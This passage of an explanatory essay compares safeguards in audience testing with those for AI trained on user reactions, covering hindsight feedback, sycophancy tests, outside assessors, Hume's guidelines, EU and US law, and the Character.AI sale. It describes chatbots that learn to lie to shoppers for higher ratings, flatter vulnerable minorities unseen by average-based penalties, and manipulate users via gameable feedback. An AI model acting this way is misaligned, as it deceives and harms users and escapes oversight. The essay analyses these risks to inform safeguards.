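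Enforcement has been light. In the 2000 presidential campaign, a Republican commercial attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan showed the word "RATS" for a thirtieth of a second as "bureaucrats" came onto the screen. Its maker denied any subliminal intent. After two Democratic senators complained, the FCC made inquiries and closed the matter without a penalty.

Broadcasters gave up little by accepting the ban on subliminal messages, because the technique was notorious and of doubtful value. The ban also does not cover ordinary audience testing. Voters can hear the word "takeover" but don't know that a consultant chose it because it frightened people in a dial session, and regulators have not treated that kind of ignorance as subliminal influence.

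Other rules protect audiences from certain messages, whether or not those messages were tested. The ICC's separate code for advertisers forbids them to exploit consumers' lack of experience, play on fear without good reason, or disguise sales material as market research. European consumer law restricts exploiting a person's misfortune to influence a purchase. In Britain, political parties can't buy advertising on television or radio. In the United States, stations may not censor candidates' own advertisements, so a claim that would be illegal in a product commercial can lawfully run in a candidate's.

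Audience research can help enforce such rules. In the 1980s Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk, without explaining that processing removed about 30 per cent of the calcium. The FTC ruled in 1991 that the campaign was misleading, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The evidence that the claim mattered included Kraft's own survey, in which 71 per cent of people rated calcium as very or extremely important to their decision to buy the slices.

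The best counterexample comes from medicine. Since 2005, drug companies in the European Union have had to consult patients about the leaflets inside medicine packets. In the usual test, 90 per cent of participants must find a given piece of information and 90 per cent of those must understand it, so about 81 per cent must do both. The law requires an outcome measure, so a company can't pass by showing that patients liked the leaflet.

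*Sesame Street*'s producers chose to run separate learning tests, but no code obliged other programme makers to do the same. Broadcasters never agreed on a common rule about showing the worm, the on-screen graph of live audience reactions. Advertisers and political campaigns have no general duty to check what audiences understood from a message they tested.

### Why the rules stop where they do

Testers need volunteers, who may refuse to take part again if they feel cheated, and clients, who will leave if a test fails to predict anything useful. Testers therefore have a reason to adopt rules on consent and accuracy, and volunteers and clients have a reason to complain when a researcher breaks those rules.

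The eventual audience has no such leverage. Viewers rarely know that anyone tested a message, and each may lose too little to complain. Suppose a misleading phrase persuades a million people to pay $2 too much for a product. Together they lose $2 million, but $2 is too little for any one of them to hire a lawyer. The seller gains from the phrase, and a testing company that refused to recommend it could lose the seller's account to a competitor.

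The Kraft case suggests a further reason why a company may prefer not to ask whether its advertisement misleads people. Asking creates a record that a regulator may later obtain. If the answer is bad, the company has to change the advertisement or risk having to explain why it knew and did nothing.

The industry has a reasonable defence. Much testing makes messages clearer. The wartime radio programme that opened in German confused its listeners until a test revealed the problem, and patients benefit when drug companies find out which sentences patients misread. False advertising is already illegal whether or not a company has tested it. A ban on testing would make honest claims harder to follow without removing dishonest ones. Pollsters can also argue that they are poorly placed to judge whether a disputed political claim is true, and that voters would not want them to have that power.

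These are good arguments against banning tests or making pollsters act as censors, but much weaker ones against checking what people understood. Nobody has counted how many tested messages became clearer and how many became more misleading, so the claim that testing mostly clarifies is plausible but unproven. The same session can make a message both clearer and more misleading, since a short familiar phrase is easier to follow than an accurate description and may leave people with the wrong idea.

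Checking for misunderstandings would cost little, because dial groups already stay for a discussion afterwards and the moderator could ask a factual question. For the "death tax", it might have been who would have to pay it. A group of 30 would reveal only serious misunderstandings. If half the public would get the answer wrong, about 10 to 20 of the group usually would too, but if only a tenth would, the moderator would expect three wrong answers and might dismiss them. A larger online survey could catch the less common misunderstanding and would cost much less than broadcasting the advertisement.

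The table classifies each safeguard by what testers, regulators or legislators have done about it. "Without enforcement" means a written rule exists but no significant penalty for breaking it is publicly known.

| Safeguard | Whom it protects | Status | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and the right to withdraw | Participants | Adopted | Research codes bind only members of the bodies that adopt them |
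| Separate consent for selling | Participants | Adopted | Clients can still use the results on everyone else |
| Honest account of a study's purpose | Participants | Adopted without enforcement | No known penalty for Television Preview |
| Limits on recording brain activity | Participants | Adopted in some places | Predicted brain responses mostly fall outside |
| Technical details and independent checks | Clients | Adopted | Clients have to ask for the checks |
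| No exaggerated neuromarketing claims | Clients | Adopted without enforcement | Vendors can trade without joining the association |
| Disclosure of methods behind published findings | Readers and voters | Adopted | Public censure is the main penalty, and private tests are exempt |
| No false attacks on opponents | Voters | Adopted without enforcement | Misleading claims about policy may not count |
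| No subliminal messages | Audiences | Adopted, seldom enforced | Words that people can see or hear are exempt |
| Test of what people understood | Audiences | Never adopted as a general rule | EU law requires it for medicine leaflets |
| Notice that a message was tested, and for what | Audiences | Never adopted | None known |
| Limit on using weaknesses that testing reveals | Audiences | Never adopted by testers | Advertising codes and consumer law forbid some appeals |

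## Which safeguards exist for AI trained on reactions

Audience testers never accepted a general duty to check what people understood from a tested message. AI developers can add such a check at more points. They can change which reactions count, limit how far training follows those reactions, or withhold a finished model. Legislators have also begun to regulate some of the results.

The easiest safeguard is to give a doubtful signal less weight. In Meta's trial of heart reactions, a lower weight reduced helpfulness much less than a higher one did, but it did not correct the signal's errors. The simulated therapy experiments showed that discarding harmful conversations before training also has limits.

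### Asking again once the result is known

A developer can also wait until people know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating of advice is partly a forecast, which a chatbot can improve by raising false hopes. In simplified form:

immediate rating = E_b[U(s)]

hindsight rating = E_P[U(s)]

Here, s is the outcome, U(s) is its value to the user, and E is an average. The first average is over b, the outcomes the user expects after the conversation, and the second is over P, the outcomes that actually follow. A chatbot can raise the first average by changing what the user believes.

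Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If a chatbot lies and leaves the shopper 90 per cent sure that one model has 8K, the shopper expects buying it to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A truthful answer leads to no purchase and scores 0. The lie therefore gets the higher immediate rating, even though it scores −1 once the shopper has bought the television and found that it lacks 8K.

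Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. An AI model played a shopper who questioned the chatbot, chose a product, learned whether it met the requirement, and then judged the service. The researchers trained one set of chatbots on these hindsight judgements and another on judgements made before the shopper knew the result. Satisfaction rose during training in both sets. The real value of the shoppers' choices also rose with hindsight judgements, but it fell below zero with immediate ones.

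They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to a company that relies on A/B tests. People rated the chatbots almost equally until they learned the result, so a test based on early ratings would have missed a large difference in the quality of the advice.

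The setting suited the method unusually well because participants had one stated requirement, read prepared answers, and found out within minutes whether the product met it. Personal advice rarely has such a clear result. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologising to a friend, they may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. The chatbot may also have changed the standards they later use to judge the outcome. Hindsight, like the ratings of Claude conversations, should help most with harm that people eventually notice.

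The reduction in flattery outside shopping was also small. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 68.5 per cent. Training on immediate feedback raised the score to 70.0, and training on hindsight lowered it to 66.7.

### Limits on what training can change

Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. It prevents some extreme changes, but it gives little protection to a small group of users. Suppose a model originally flatters vulnerable users 10 per cent of the time and training raises this to 90 per cent. Counting only the choice between flattery and honesty, the change for those users, measured by KL divergence, is:

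0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

If vulnerable users make up 2 per cent of users and nothing changes for the others, the average change is only about 0.035, so a developer who watches the average will see almost nothing. Vulnerable users count for only 2 per cent of both the reward and the penalty, so the penalty restrains the model no more strongly when it targets a minority. To detect the change, the developer would have to measure it separately for each group, which means knowing which groups to look for.

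Carroll and colleagues tested a preference-shift penalty on simulated users. It penalizes the effect on users instead of the change in the model. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) supports this approach but warns that people's preferences are so complex and noisy that designers may not be able to foresee a system's influence.

The difficulty is greater for a chatbot, because a person's growing habit of letting it settle moral questions may leave no obvious trace in the data, while a growing taste for cooking videos shows up in their clicks. Some shifts are also deliberate and arguably good, as in a 2021 attempt to use a recommender to make its users less polarised, so someone has to decide which changes to allow.

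### What OpenAI checks before release

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a launch. It published results with GPT-5 in August 2025. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. Sycophancy also fell sharply in early measurements of real conversations. These results are useful, but readers can't tell from them what score would have stopped the launch.

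OpenAI has set clearer thresholds for other dangers. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models as high-capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and it added safeguards as a result. It found that none reached the corresponding threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's scheme has no such rating for flattery or emotional dependence. It had one for persuasion until OpenAI removed it in April 2025.

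Education offers an outcome measure close to the one *Sesame Street* used. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* describes a randomized trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams with either ChatGPT's study mode or ordinary online resources and no AI. Those using study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics. They also scored higher in neuroscience, but that difference was statistically inconclusive.

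The trial measured what students could do, not how much they liked the tool. But the comparison group used no AI, so the trial can't show whether study mode teaches better than ChatGPT's usual answers, which students might prefer because they take less effort. In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), OpenAI accepts that a final exam is not enough and proposes tracking learners' progress over time. That would be a stronger check, particularly if a poor result could delay a release.

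OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

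*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the spec that directly addresses training on reactions. It warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they had not anticipated, and it also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond if they noticed consequences they had overlooked or had longer to think. For example, the model can point out that someone might regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision.

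This is a sensible response to the worry that a company will become paternalistic if it discounts approval. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. With flattery, the difficult cases are those where agreeing with the user might be right. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

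### What outside evaluators can see

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most relevant project, a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted).

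That could reveal a weak manipulation test, but it might not show whether a model had learned to manipulate from users' votes. For that, the assessors would need to see how OpenAI collected, weighted and used the votes. Neither company names users' reactions as a subject of the assessments. Earlier access was narrower. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received two versions of the model, its unedited reasoning, a guide to the coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire. None of this was reaction data, but METR had little need of it because it was mainly measuring performance on software tasks. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the published report.

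Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access for outside researchers in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, which followed a similar pledge by Anthropic. But he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

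The public knows even less. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI zero on disclosure of how it acquired the data for its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had said only that the sources included information from users, as well as public, licensed and specially produced material. Outsiders can't tell from that whether a user's thumbs-up became a reward, helped OpenAI choose between versions or had no effect.

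To do a useful audit, evaluators would need the definition and weight of each reaction signal, A/B results divided by type of user, and some of the conversations behind those results. The Advertising Research Foundation's review of neuromarketing vendors gave advertisers something comparable. Chatbot conversations are far more private than reactions to a commercial, so a developer might reasonably insist that evaluators work inside its systems and publish only totals.

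### The Hume Initiative

Hume AI helped create a nonprofit, the Hume Initiative, whose *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* cover any technology designed to respond to cues of emotion. *An initiative to steer the future of AI*, also from the Hume Initiative, warns that software could reinforce unhealthy temptations when people are most vulnerable to them.

The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* call for developers to obtain ongoing informed consent from everyone the technology affects. Ongoing consent suits a system that keeps changing better than a single agreement at sign-up does. The principles also treat affected people as the best judges of their own wellbeing, once they have learned how the technology affects their daily lives. That condition resembles hindsight feedback and has the same weakness, because people may not connect a slow decline in their friendships with a chatbot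 they enjoy.

The Hume Initiative's list of unsupported uses includes manipulation and "optimising for user engagement", according to AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*. Hume AI advertises user satisfaction as its target, which differs from engagement but is still a reaction. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* defines wellbeing as the experience of living a good life. A pleasant call could raise satisfaction without improving wellbeing in that sense, so Hume AI would need to measure the two separately.

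These guidelines are more binding than many research codes because Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* require every commercial application that uses its programming tools to follow them as a condition of service. But Hume AI would have to enforce the rules against its own paying customers, and AOL noted that Hume AI's chief executive was a member of the Initiative.

Other companies can adopt a newer voluntary standard, 7014.1, on AI that imitates empathy, which the engineering association IEEE approved in February 2026. Andrew McStay of the Emotional AI Lab chaired the working group, and the lab summarises one requirement as no manipulation, sycophancy or "engagement tricks". In *Emulated empathy*, McStay (2025) asked whether such a voluntary standard could counter the risks. The standard gives responsible designers a specification to follow and buyers something to ask for, but a company that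 profits from long conversations with its companion app can ignore it.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
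- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The law covers effects as well as objectives, so a company can violate it without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate people because human feedback can be gamed. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but they describe almost exactly what happened in the simulated therapy experiments.

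The harm condition is harder to meet. A chatbot that persuades someone in crisis to stop taking medicine could easily meet it. The flattering chatbot that left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives probably would not, even if millions used it. The Act recognises that harm can build up over time, but a regulator would still need to show that the chatbot caused it, and the company usually holds the data needed to do so.

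A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies even if the system uses no deceptive technique, but the threshold of significant harm is the same. Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, but loneliness after a divorce may not, even though a chatbot could detect and exploit it.

The Act also forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and no one has to prove harm. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so it does not apply to software that infers sadness from typed messages. Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre could not track its employees' emotions by voice, but the ban would not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. A companion app can therefore analyse a user's voice at home, subject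 to other rules. For example, since August 2026, anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system has had to tell the people exposed to it.

Alan Cowen, Hume AI's founder, argued on the podcast network TWiT that blanket bans might stop researchers from finding out whether emotional AI helps or harms people. The Act partly addresses this concern by exempting systems built solely for scientific research. But the exemption would not clearly cover a study of a commercial product already in use at a school, where evidence of its effects might be most useful.

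### American laws on companion chatbots

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol. For users known to be minors, operators must also give reminders at least every three hours to take a break and take measures against sexual content. The California law allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

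These laws deal with dangerous conversations and with people mistaking AI for a human, but they do not regulate which reactions an operator may use for training. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

Another California bill came closer to a rule against sycophancy. AB 1064 would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could foreseeably, among other things, put validating a child ahead of factual accuracy or safety, according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*. The governor vetoed it in October 2025, fearing that such broad restrictions would amount to a ban on minors using the products. His objection has some merit, since a developer could hardly guarantee that a model would never validate a child's mistake. A law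 that required testing and set a maximum rate for such responses would be easier to meet.

Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, restricts manipulative engagement techniques with minors, such as excessive praise meant to prolong use and expressions of loneliness or guilt when a child tries to leave. The restriction applies whether a designer wrote the behaviour or training produced it, but it does not protect adults.

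State attorneys general can also use general consumer law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 42 of them wrote to AI companies in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Kentucky has since sued over a chatbot, seeking penalties, the surrender of profits and a permanent court order. Such a case could force a company to hand over internal records that might show whether it knew a popular behaviour was harmful.

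### The sale of Character.AI

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it offered its user data for sale along with its platform. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The data included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, linked to profiles, IP addresses and risk scores that the company had assigned to some users.

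Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, citing the company's statement in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, they complained that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review the sale. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a standard sale contract had left out all nine conditions the states had proposed.

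Smirks and Pangs, a company formed in November and backed by a New York investment firm, won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the data must move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that accounts and data of under-18s will not be transferred.

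Many users probably want to keep their histories, so a rule that destroyed all the data would hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. But letting users keep their histories doesn't justify letting the buyer use the conversations for other purposes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the November contract depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent, and that its privacy promises ended when the sale closed. The court can still add conditions and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

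The sale also includes Character.AI's models. If the company trained them on minors' conversations, withholding the minors' accounts from the sale will not remove what the models learned. A developer may still own a model shaped by a conversation it has deleted, whereas a polling firm could destroy a participant's dial readings and leave the client with only an average.

### When the panel is also the audience

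Some of these safeguards address protections that audience testers never adopted, though each leaves a gap of its own.

| Gap in audience testing | Nearest safeguard for AI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No general duty to check understanding | Sycophancy tests and learning trials | Developers choose the tests and pass marks |
| No notice that a message was tested | Notice that the user is talking to a machine | Which reactions trained it, and towards what |
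| Few limits on exploiting weaknesses | EU bans and Washington's rule for minors | Milder harm, and many lonely or distressed adults |
| No scrutiny of private tests | Outside assessors at OpenAI | Reaction data is not a stated subject |
| Codes that bind only members | Hume AI's conditions for its customers | Companies that use another supplier |

None of these safeguards restores the separation between research subjects and audience that the research codes depend on. Continuous learning combines the two roles. Cursor could release a retrained model every five hours, so a programmer who rejected a suggestion in the morning might get a model altered by that rejection in the afternoon. A colleague who refused to share any data would get the same model. A person who walked out of a dial session stopped being a subject and could usually avoid the advertisement too, but a user who opts out of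 training remains part of the audience.

Asking for separate consent for different uses of reactions could address part of the problem. A company might ask once for permission to use reactions to improve the product for everyone, and again before adapting replies to influence what a particular user buys, believes or does. Learning that someone likes short answers would need only the first permission, while learning which worries make that person renew a subscription would need the second. The boundary will sometimes be unclear, and people often accept terms without reading them, so consent can't be the only protection.

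A developer could also restore the separation between testing and training by keeping a panel of volunteers whose reactions are never used in training. It would randomly assign them to the new or old model, then measure learning, accuracy or wellbeing after several months. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation with 80 per cent probability takes about 1,600 people in each group. If the harm affects only the most vulnerable 2 per cent, the developer would need about 80,000 people in each group to include enough of them, unless it recruited such users deliberately. It would also have to replace the volunteers from time to time, because repeatedly choosing the model that did best with the same panel would turn the panel's results into another signal to optimize.

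Medical researchers have long studied people they also intend to help. In many large clinical trials, a committee independent of the sponsor reviews interim results and can recommend stopping the trial. A similar committee for a chatbot would need regular outcome data and a developer committed to acting on its advice. The committee would work more slowly than an algorithm that updates every five hours, so the developer would have to limit how much the model could change between reviews.
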